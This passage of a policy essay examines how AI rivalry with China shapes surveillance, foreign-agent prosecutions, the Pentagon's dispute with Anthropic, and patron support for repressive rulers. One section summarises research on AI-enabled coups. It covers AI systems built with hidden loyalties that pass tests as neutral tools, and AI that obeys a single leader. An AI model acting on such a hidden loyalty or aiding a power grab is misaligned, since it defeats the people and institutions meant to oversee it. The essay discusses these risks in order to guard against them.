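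The notice does not mention AI, data centres or any particular protest. Klippenstein inferred the connection from Trump's posts two days earlier, which is reasonable but unproven. He also writes that anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals must notify the government, but omits the most important condition, that they do so as that power's agent. A farmer who opposes a data centre because it would drain the local wells is not an agent, even if the Chinese government welcomes the opposition.

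Other readers thought the department had different protesters in mind. In a letter republished in Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026), the People's Forum, a New York group, took the notice as a threat to people who oppose the war with Iran and the blockade of Cuba. House Republicans had recently subpoenaed the group and two others. Officials may simply have wanted to publicise the law, since the day before the notice the department had announced charges against five people accused of planning attacks and murders for Russian intelligence (Justice Department, *Members of Russian Intelligence Services Network Charged with Conspiring to Finance Terrorism*, 2026). But a warning about demonstrations seems an odd way to follow up those charges. Two former Justice Department lawyers discussed the notice in a podcast,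 *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026), whose description calls the notice "unusual".

The following week, two House Republicans urged the tax authorities to examine China-linked funding of opposition to data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*). The Justice Department appears not to have charged anyone for opposing a data centre. On 18 November, it announced a foreign-agent case against a Russian man accused of spying on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company (Justice Department, 2026, *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*).

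There is little public evidence that China is behind the opposition to data centres. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that China was paying his opponents. He later conceded that he had "no evidence", and two groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation, Hampton reports. In a Gallup survey, 71 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their area. China could still be amplifying the opposition, and Singham's network does publish against data centres. But noise and the risk of higher electricity bills are enough to explain why people don't want one nearby.

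The breadth of that opposition also makes the accusation harder to use, because most Americans now know someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby, whereas few knew a communist in 1951. The people at risk are the organisers, who sign the letters and apply for the grants. The government can investigate them without accusing the other 71 percent.

### Industry requests and AI watch lists

AI industry groups have spent months asking the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, alongside dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that the change would let companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens. Boguslaw's unnamed sources say its main effect would be to increase surveillance of AI's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the classification,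 gives a different reason for it. The group argues that so many other critical industries now depend on AI that it needs its own category.

An operator needs to warn the FBI about an attempted break-in or a bomb threat, but it doesn't need to pass on the names of people who spoke at a planning meeting. A rule could allow companies to share only evidence of a crime or an attack on their systems.

According to the summary of another article by Boguslaw in Reason, the FBI has also been seeking AI tools to flag Americans before they act, while the focus of the terrorist watch list moves towards domestic dissent. Such tools would make it much easier to connect critics with a foreign power. Until 2014, analysts at the National Security Agency could search phone records up to three steps away from a suspect. If everyone has 40 contacts and none of them overlap, the third step alone takes in 64,000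 people. In 1967 the CIA needed clerks to follow such chains, but software can do it in seconds for every organiser in the country. With so many chains, nearly everyone will turn out to be linked to someone suspicious.

The legal consequences also grow if officials call the foreign link terrorism instead of lobbying. Faiza Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns that false claims of terrorist links could let the government turn tools built to fight Islamic State on its opponents at home.

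### When the threat is real

Foreign governments do run secret political operations in the United States. In May 2026, Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. Chinese officials directed her to publish propaganda before she took office, according to Mondaq. Two days after her plea, a jury convicted Lu Jianwang over a secret Chinese police station in Manhattan, according to Pickard's *Foreign Agent Crackdown Continues*. Prosecutors also say the Russian state broadcaster RT secretly sent $9.7 million to a Tennessee media company, according to JD Supra's *Two Russian Media Operatives Indicted for Conspiracy to Violate FARA*.

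People who watched that company's videos had good reason to want to know who was paying for them. Disclosure is the least intrusive way to tell them, because the speaker can keep speaking. Choi, in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Eun Young Choi Delivers Keynote Address*, said the right response to foreign propaganda is more speech and more disclosure, and rejected censorship. The Lu case shows that such laws can also protect dissidents, since prosecutors said Chinese officials had asked him to help find a pro-democracy activist in California.

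FARA gives prosecutors broad discretion. King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century* explains that the law covers people who act at a foreign principal's "request" as well as on its orders, and that the government does not have to prove the agent intended or caused any harm. For decades the main safeguard was prosecutors' own restraint, and they brought only seven criminal cases under the law between 1966 and 2015, according to Fox News.

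Courts have not consistently narrowed FARA. In February 2026 a New York judge refused to dismiss charges against a former CIA analyst accused of helping South Korea, rejecting her argument that the law chills protected speech (Setty, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*, 2026). In August an appeals court upheld the convictions of four activists, including leaders of the African People's Socialist Party, for conspiring to act as Russian agents, according to *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026) in The Militant, a socialist weekly that opposed the ruling. The jury had acquitted them of being agents, and all four received probation. The Biden administration brought their case under a related criminal law, section 951, so the readiness to prosecute activists over foreign ties is not confined to one party.

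Elections are another check, and politicians find it hard to ignore a large majority against data centres. But elections protect a small, unpopular group much less. American voters did not know about COINTELPRO and so did not end it, and Uyghurs have no vote.

### Telling security measures from pretexts

The most useful test is what a government must show before it can act against someone.

| Measure | Foreign link the government must show | Independent check |
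|---|---|---|
| FARA, United States | Acting at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control | Judges and juries |
| Russia's law of 2012 | Foreign money and political activity | Weak at home; Moscow ignored the European court |
| Russia's law since December 2022 | "Foreign influence", with or without money | Weak |
| Georgia's law of 2024 | More than 20 percent of income from abroad | Courts under growing government pressure |
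| COINTELPRO | None | None until the burglary |
| Xinjiang's police platform | None, though foreign contacts count against people | None |

An accusation of foreign "influence" is harder for a defendant to dispute than one of direction by a foreign government, because direction is a fact about what someone did, while influence is close to an opinion about what they think. The change in Russia's law shows how easily a government can switch from direction to influence while keeping the label "foreign agent". Georgia's copy of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) shows that even a well-worded law can be abused without independent courts.

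A government that sincerely fears foreign influence should also act against it when its critics are not involved, and the American record on this is mixed. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Saul Ewing. That September a presidential memorandum redirected enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) towards non-governmental organisations and Americans with close foreign ties, according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*. Relaxing the rules for lobbyists and then warning demonstrators makes the foreign threat look like a pretext. But the Justice Department continued to win convictions of Chinese agents, and in May 2026 a Miami jury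 convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman, according to FARA.us.

The size and duration of the response also matter. Charging five people over a murder plot is proportionate to the threat, but detaining a million people because of a few thousand fighters abroad is not. Congress gave parts of the Patriot Act an expiry date, so it had to vote on them again, which gave opponents of bulk phone surveillance a chance to challenge it in 2015. FARA and the Russian and Georgian laws have no expiry date.

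These tests are easiest to apply to prosecutions. If the Justice Department charges a data-centre campaigner under FARA, it will have to identify the foreign principal and show what that principal asked for. An official who adds the same campaigner to a watch list because software found a suspicious contact does not have to show a judge anything, and the campaigner may never find out. AI will probably add far more names to watch lists than to indictments, so an independent body would need to see why the software flagged each person and have the power to remove names from the list.

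## How AI competition concentrates control over AI itself

People outside a government agency can stop it from misusing AI only if they know what it is doing and have the power to object. In the United States, company engineers, judges, members of Congress and state officials sometimes have both. Competition with China gives the federal government reasons to bypass all of them. The government can classify AI work, merge rival projects into one, compel companies to supply it, or override state and sector rules.

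### Secrecy and a single project

At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into wasteful war spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned and asked him to leave it alone, and Truman did. He received a full briefing on the bomb only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. The fear of a German bomb was a good reason for secrecy, but that secrecy also kept Congress from debating a weapon it was funding.

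Some people want similar government control of frontier AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would draw the leading companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a military chain of command, not a chief executive, should control something so dangerous. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

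In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose merging Western AGI projects into one. They grant that a merger would end the race between American companies, which could leave more time for safety work, and that there would be fewer buildings to guard. But China might respond by speeding up or trying harder to steal the results, so the overall effect on racing and on security is unclear. The effect on power is easier to predict. The head of a single project would not face the checks that exist when several companies have similar models, because customers can then leave any one of them, employees can move to a competitor, and outsiders can compare what the companies say.

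Supporters reply that nobody elected the heads of AI companies either, and that a public project would answer to Congress. That is a fair point about ordinary government programmes, but it is weaker for a secret one, as Truman's inquiry shows. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission only in 1946, after the government had built and used the bomb.

### Coups that need few people

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar take the worry further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs officers to give the orders, soldiers to follow them and officials to keep working afterwards, but advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state could fill those jobs with AI systems that obey him personally, leaving nobody to refuse an illegal order. A developer could also build a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it passes its tests as a neutral military tool but later works for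 one side. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than its opponents.

No coup has worked this way, and the argument depends on AI that can do the jobs of officers and senior officials. But the link to rivalry is plausible, because a government that fears falling behind will automate its armed forces sooner, test the systems for less time, and restrict access to its best models to keep them from foreign spies. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several branches of government to have access to the strongest systems.

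Rivalry with China also gives US military leaders a reason to check AI models for hidden loyalties, since a foreign agent could have planted them. But it gives them no reason to accept oversight of their own conduct by Congress or the courts.

### The Pentagon's terms

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the language of a race in setting the Pentagon's own rules. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. Hegseth told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials who refuse a data request from the department's AI office have seven days to justify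 the refusal. He also gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth praised competition between small teams rather than asking for a single project, and he wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. Under his strategy, companies still compete to supply the AI but lose any say over how the military uses it.

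One supplier, Anthropic, refused. The company, which makes the Claude models, had worked with defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for them permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only as written terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor switch the model off.

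When the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, still endorsed using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries".

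At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's other partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government require companies to fill its orders, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implies that Anthropic endangers national security, while the second implies that national security depends on it.

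Compulsory supply would take away an AI company's ability to refuse the government. The Supreme Court stopped something similar in 1952, when it ruled 6 to 3 that President Truman had no authority to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. But Truman had acted without authorization from Congress. An AI company would have a harder case against an order under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed, although lawyers disagree about whether the act can force a company to change its product or its terms.

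Hegseth chose the label. On 27 February, the day after Amodei publicly refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal letter came on 4 March. Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written a four-page memorandum to justify it, which cited, among other things, Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day the letter came, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

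The military also kept using Claude, including to choose targets in the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026).

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" and found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism.

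Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, and that the designation broke the law Hegseth had cited. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system, and she found little evidence of that risk. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the models after delivery, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every version before use, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The law also let Hegseth exclude a supplier only from certain national security systems, so he could not use it to order every defence contractor to stop dealing with that supplier.

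The Pentagon remained free to choose another company, as Lin said. After the ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had some basis, because the designation under the second law was still in force.

Challenges to that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which declined on 8 April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The conflict was the war with Iran. The order is only partial evidence of how AI rivalry affects the courts, because a judge who defers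 to the Pentagon during a war may defer less in a long peacetime contest with China.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk partly as a risk that someone will "manipulate" a system, and the majority held that a company can do this without bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as focusing on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant to stop deceptive saboteurs, and that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

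| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Latest ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon |
| Does a supply-chain risk require hostile intent? | Yes, under the older law | No, under the 2018 law |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing first? | No, and the Constitution required one | The Constitution did not require more |
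| What follows | The government may drop Anthropic as a supplier but may not punish it | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

If the second ruling stands, the Pentagon could apply the same label to any supplier that openly enforces a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

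### Who decides what is lawful

The government argues that the president and Congress should decide how the military fights because voters elected them and did not elect Amodei. Common Dreams reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". He also said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that commanders cannot plan around a tool if its maker keeps control over lawful uses of it. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

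This is a serious argument, and the research on coups supports part of it. Davidson and colleagues count company executives among the people who might seize power, and an army that depended on a model with a hidden loyalty to its maker would be in danger. The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware. If the lawyers are right, the Pentagon has the same problem with every supplier, including those that accepted all its terms.

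The argument is weaker on surveillance, because "any lawful use" restrains the government only as much as the law does. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a file on each person. Officials can also act on their own interpretation of the law until someone stops them. The National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records had run for nine years before an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it.

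Autonomous weapons matter here too, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Rival suppliers and their staff

Anthropic's refusal hurt the government much less because competitors could supply it instead. Huamani reports in *Judge* (2026) that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract allowed all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law for its limits. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

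Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted all lawful uses of its AI on classified systems. In April, Google reportedly also agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose, under a contract that says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance but gives Google no veto.

By September, the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal had inconvenienced the government for roughly seven months. In the ledger, a company's refusal raises the cost of enforcement (E), but only by the cost of switching suppliers.

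Suppose a government wants something objectionable and asks four companies, each with an independent 50 percent chance of refusing. All four will refuse only one time in sixteen, whereas a sole supplier with the same chance of refusing would do so half the time. Having several AI companies therefore makes it easier for a government to find one that will do what it wants, although it also makes it harder for any one company to seize power. A sole supplier's refusal might not last, since the government would have strong reason to compel it or take it over.

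Google's history shows the same problem over a longer period. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and by 2026 the military was using Claude mainly through Palantir's version of Maven. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, citing a global competition for AI leadership and saying that democracies should lead. Its explanation is unusually direct evidence of rivalry weakening a company's limits on surveillance.

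In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic. They are hard to replace, so their employers have a reason to listen to them. But staff can object only to what they know about, and few of them have the security clearance to see how an intelligence agency uses their model. Their leverage will also shrink if AI takes over more of their research. The punishment of Anthropic may also have given their employers a reason not to listen. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with doubts about the consequences of working with it, and the company estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

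### Deregulation in the name of the race

Governments have also used the race to argue against rules for AI companies in general. The law professor Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that each government drops its rules because it fears the other, and that both end up less safe without either gaining a lasting lead. By one measure he cites, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He sees little sense in giving up permanent protections for a lead that may last less than a year.

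The usual reply is that a short lead could still be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Abiri also argues that clear rules help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability, though this is true of only some rules. He is mostly concerned with accidents and weapons, so his argument bears on repression only indirectly. For example, a law that makes a developer publish its safety tests also lets outsiders find out what its models can do for the police.

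In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. They had a point about the burden, since state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year. But governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and in July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December congressional leaders left a similar proposal out of the annual defence bill.

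Trump then tried to do some of it by executive order. On 11 December he directed the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws that conflicted with his policy, and the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it found onerous. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. However, a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI that same month. California had passed one in September that requires large developers to publish safety plans and protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help an engineer who finds a hidden loyalty in a model.

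The order mainly threatened states' AI rules for companies. Trump told the officials drafting a national AI law not to override states' rules on how their own governments buy and use AI. Maine could therefore keep its law, which has restricted face recognition by police and other officials since 2021.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include many used by police, by up to sixteen months. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready, but the proposal was part of a wider effort to cut regulation after a 2024 report warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. The proposal left the act's bans in place, including the one on most live face recognition by police in public places.

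American states have no comparable power over the federal government. California can require an AI company to publish its safety plans, but it cannot tell the Army or the FBI how to use that company's models. Congress can, and if it wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, they would apply to every supplier's models, and the Pentagon could no longer object that a vendor had set them.

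## Foreign support for repressive governments and the trade in surveillance AI

Congress can limit what American companies do for the American government, but most governments that want surveillance AI depend on foreign powers and companies to supply it. Rivalry can give powerful states a reason to help the opponents of a hostile ruler, as the United States helped Solidarity in Poland, but it also gives them a reason to protect friendly rulers from their own people.

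### Why patrons tolerate abuses

A patron state can threaten to stop paying a ruler who jails his critics, but he will believe the threat only if the patron would be better off carrying it out. Suppose the alliance is worth 6 to the patron, and embarrassment over the ruler's abuses offsets 2 of that. Cutting him off would end the embarrassment but might drive him to the rival power. If there is an even chance of that, the patron expects to lose 3 and gain only 2, so it will keep paying. The threat is believable only if the chance of his changing sides is below one in three. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows why a ruler gains from exaggerating how easily he might defect.

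Devpolicy's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024), an overview of research on Cold War aid, describes donors looking for governments that will change their policies for the least aid. Dictators can often offer such deals because they can hand over an air base, for example, without asking a parliament.

The United States also tried to choose who governed other countries. In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsay O'Rourke counts 64 covert and six open American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. According to a review that the online shop Desertcart reproduces, the United States aided authoritarian leaders in 44 of the covert cases and tried to promote a democratic revolution in an authoritarian state in only eight. American-backed forces took power in 25 cases and failed in 39. Most of the covert operations did not stay secret, according to War on the Rocks' *When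 the world's at stake* (2019).

Some of the targets were elected governments, such as Guatemala's in 1954. *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* notes that scholars who believe democracies don't fight each other often reply that these were not stable, long-established democracies. That may be a sound defense of the theory, but Guatemalans still lived under mostly military governments for the next three decades.

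O'Rourke's count mostly leaves out routine support for rulers already in power, and it covers only one side of the Cold War. The Soviet Union airlifted arms to Ethiopia's Mengistu Haile Mariam in 1977 and 1978 while his government was killing thousands of suspected opponents in the Red Terror. East Germany's Stasi trained Mengistu's security officers.

### Mobutu's Zaire

The United States backed Joseph Mobutu, a Congolese army officer, before he ruled the country. In 1960 Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister of the newly independent Congo, asked the Soviet Union for help against a secession. The CIA plotted to poison Lumumba and gave money to Mobutu, who removed him from power that September. Mobutu took power himself in 1965 and later renamed the country Zaire. In 1966 he had four former ministers hanged in front of a huge crowd, and he soon banned every party but his own.

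Mobutu was good at reminding Washington that he had alternatives. He visited Beijing in 1973 and came back with aid. In June 1975 he accused the CIA of plotting against him and expelled the American ambassador. The United States did not punish him, because civil war was breaking out in neighbouring Angola and the CIA needed Zaire as a route for arms to forces fighting the Soviet Union's allies.

President Carter took office in 1977 and made human rights a theme of his foreign policy. Within weeks, rebels based in Angola invaded Zaire's main mining province, and France flew in Moroccan troops to save President Mobutu. When the rebels returned in 1978, French and Belgian paratroopers drove them out, and American aircraft carried supplies and troops. Carter's officials pressed Mobutu over corruption and political prisoners, but he had already seen four governments help defeat the two invasions.

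Western lenders knew that corruption was diverting their loans to Zaire. The International Monetary Fund sent a German banker, Erwin Blumenthal, to work inside the country's central bank in 1978, and in 1982 he reported that corruption left creditors no prospect of getting their money back. The fund lent Zaire more money the following year. In the same period, Mobutu repeatedly jailed Étienne Tshisekedi and other members of parliament who had founded an opposition party.

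In 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Mobutu promised multiparty politics. Soldiers then attacked students at the University of Lubumbashi. Belgium suspended its aid, and in November the US Congress cut off military aid and stopped sending economic aid through the government. By 1993 the United States, Belgium and France were refusing him visas. His patrons finally carried out their threat because he no longer had a rival superpower to turn to.

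Losing a patron can weaken a repressive ruler without bringing a better government to power. Mobutu's loss of foreign support helped Zaireans less than might be expected. He blocked the transition to democracy and stayed in office for seven more years, paying his guards while other soldiers looted the capital. France began working with him again in 1994, when about a million Rwandan refugees crossed into Zaire and France needed his cooperation. Rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda overthrew him in 1997, and their leader, Laurent Kabila, never held an election.

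### Aid to Africa before and after the Cold War

Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, tested whether other African countries followed the same pattern as Zaire by reanalysing an earlier study of aid and democracy in 48 sub-Saharan countries. The earlier study had found that countries receiving more aid became slightly more democratic between 1975 and 1997. Dunning divided the period at 1987, when the Soviet Union was withdrawing from Africa.

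| Period | Link between aid and democracy |
|---|---|
| 1975 to 1997, all years | Small and positive |
| 1975 to 1986 | No detectable link |
| 1987 to 1997 | Positive and statistically significant |

Dunning argues that donors could not credibly demand reform while they feared losing clients to Moscow. The timing fits this explanation, but a great deal else happened around 1987. African governments were deep in debt, and from 1989 their citizens could see one-party states collapsing in Eastern Europe. The Cold War also ended for every country at once, so there is no comparison group of countries where it continued.

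*Did aid promote democracy* (2015) offers another explanation, which is that donors began to monitor their money more closely. This left African rulers with less to spend on supporters and forced them to concede political rights. The paper tests this using technical assistance, a form of aid that donors supervise closely and rulers find hard to divert. The two explanations fit together well, because a donor that is afraid to offend a client government will not closely check how it spends the aid.

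In *Aid Is Not Oil*, Bermeo looked beyond Africa at the years from 1973 to 2010 and found that, on average, aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War. But authoritarian governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change afterwards. A ruler can therefore expect leniency whenever a powerful state needs him badly enough, whether before or after 1989.

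AI rivalry is making more countries strategically important again, for their minerals, electricity, data centres and votes on technical standards. The United States agreed in 2025 to supply advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which tolerates much dissent. The main condition it discussed in public was that the chips must not reach China. The United States closed its main aid agency that July, so it has less aid that it can threaten to withhold.

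### How repression can strengthen an AI industry

Rivalry has given patrons a reason to overlook repression by other governments, and it may also make repression at home useful for competing in AI. In *AI-tocracy*, the source of the evidence on Chinese police hiring, Beraja and colleagues argue that unrest leads police to buy face recognition, which reduces later unrest, and that the contracts help the companies that win them to innovate.

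They tested this with three sets of records: 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in Chinese cities and prefectures from 2014 to 2020, nearly three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019, and the software registrations of 7,837 face-recognition companies. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

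| Step | What the economists compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest leads to purchases | The same places in quarters with more and less unrest | One standard deviation more unrest was followed by 0.2 standard deviations more purchases |
| Purchases reduce unrest | The effect of protest-friendly weather in places with more and less police AI | The effect was about a quarter smaller, or half with cameras |
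| Contracts lead to innovation | The same companies before and after a first police contract in a restive area | About 10 more software products in two years, a rise of 49 percent |
| Contracts lead to exports | The same companies before and after such a contract | The chance of starting to export tripled |

Police might buy AI for reasons that also cause unrest, such as rapid growth in a city, so the economists used the weather again. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, but it is unlikely to be a reason for police to buy software three months later. When the economists used only the unrest that such weather predicted, the estimated effect on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather on its own, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

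The last two steps matter most for rivalry. A face-recognition company needs a lot of video, and a police contract can provide footage from thousands of street cameras. What its engineers learn from that footage also improves the products the company sells to shops and banks. About half of the ten additional products were for commercial customers, though the program that sorted products by type of customer was right only 72 percent of the time. Companies that won contracts had not been growing faster than others beforehand, and the economists found no sign that companies without contracts were worse off as a result.

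The economists also compared police contracts with ones from hospitals, schools and other public bodies in the same restive areas. Police contracts led to about 10 more products over two years than the others did. After they adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to 4, with a standard error almost as large. The economists think this adjustment removes too much, since a large contract may be one way police help a company. When they used weather to predict where unrest would occur, the difference stayed at about 4 after the adjustment and was statistically significant. So police work probably helps these companies more than other government work does, but how much more is uncertain.

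In the ledger, these gains raise the benefit of repression (B). In the case where rivalry made people more valuable, costs of 11 outweighed a benefit of 10. If repression also gives the country an AI industry worth another 2 to the ruler, B rises to 12 and he represses after all. He only needs to notice that the companies serving his police are doing well abroad, and does not need to have planned it.

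### Limits of the evidence from China

*AI-tocracy* counts new software products, most of which the economists describe as small inventions. The contracts it studies end in 2019, before language models became the centre of AI competition, and police contracts probably helped less with those models. Street camera footage is much better for training face recognition than for training a model that writes code. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and SenseTime, once a leading seller of surveillance systems to Chinese cities, turned towards generative AI as local governments ran short of money.

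Repression may make censorship AI less accurate. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes a study by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. People who live with censorship avoid saying what they think, so an AI trained on their posts learns little about what they would say in a crisis. Adding more such posts hardly improved the model's accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it considerably.

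Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on freer countries for accurate information. This is a real weakness, but it affects their ability to learn what people think more than their ability to find them, because people can keep their opinions off Weibo but still have to walk past cameras to get to work. Large language models may also have reduced the problem since 2023, because developers train them on text from around the world, including much that Chinese censors would delete.

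The system also has limits. Demonstrations against China's pandemic lockdowns spread across the country in 2022 despite extensive censorship and surveillance, and some participants openly criticised the national leadership, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. But police then traced people partly through their phones, and surveillance made it much easier to punish those who had joined the protests.

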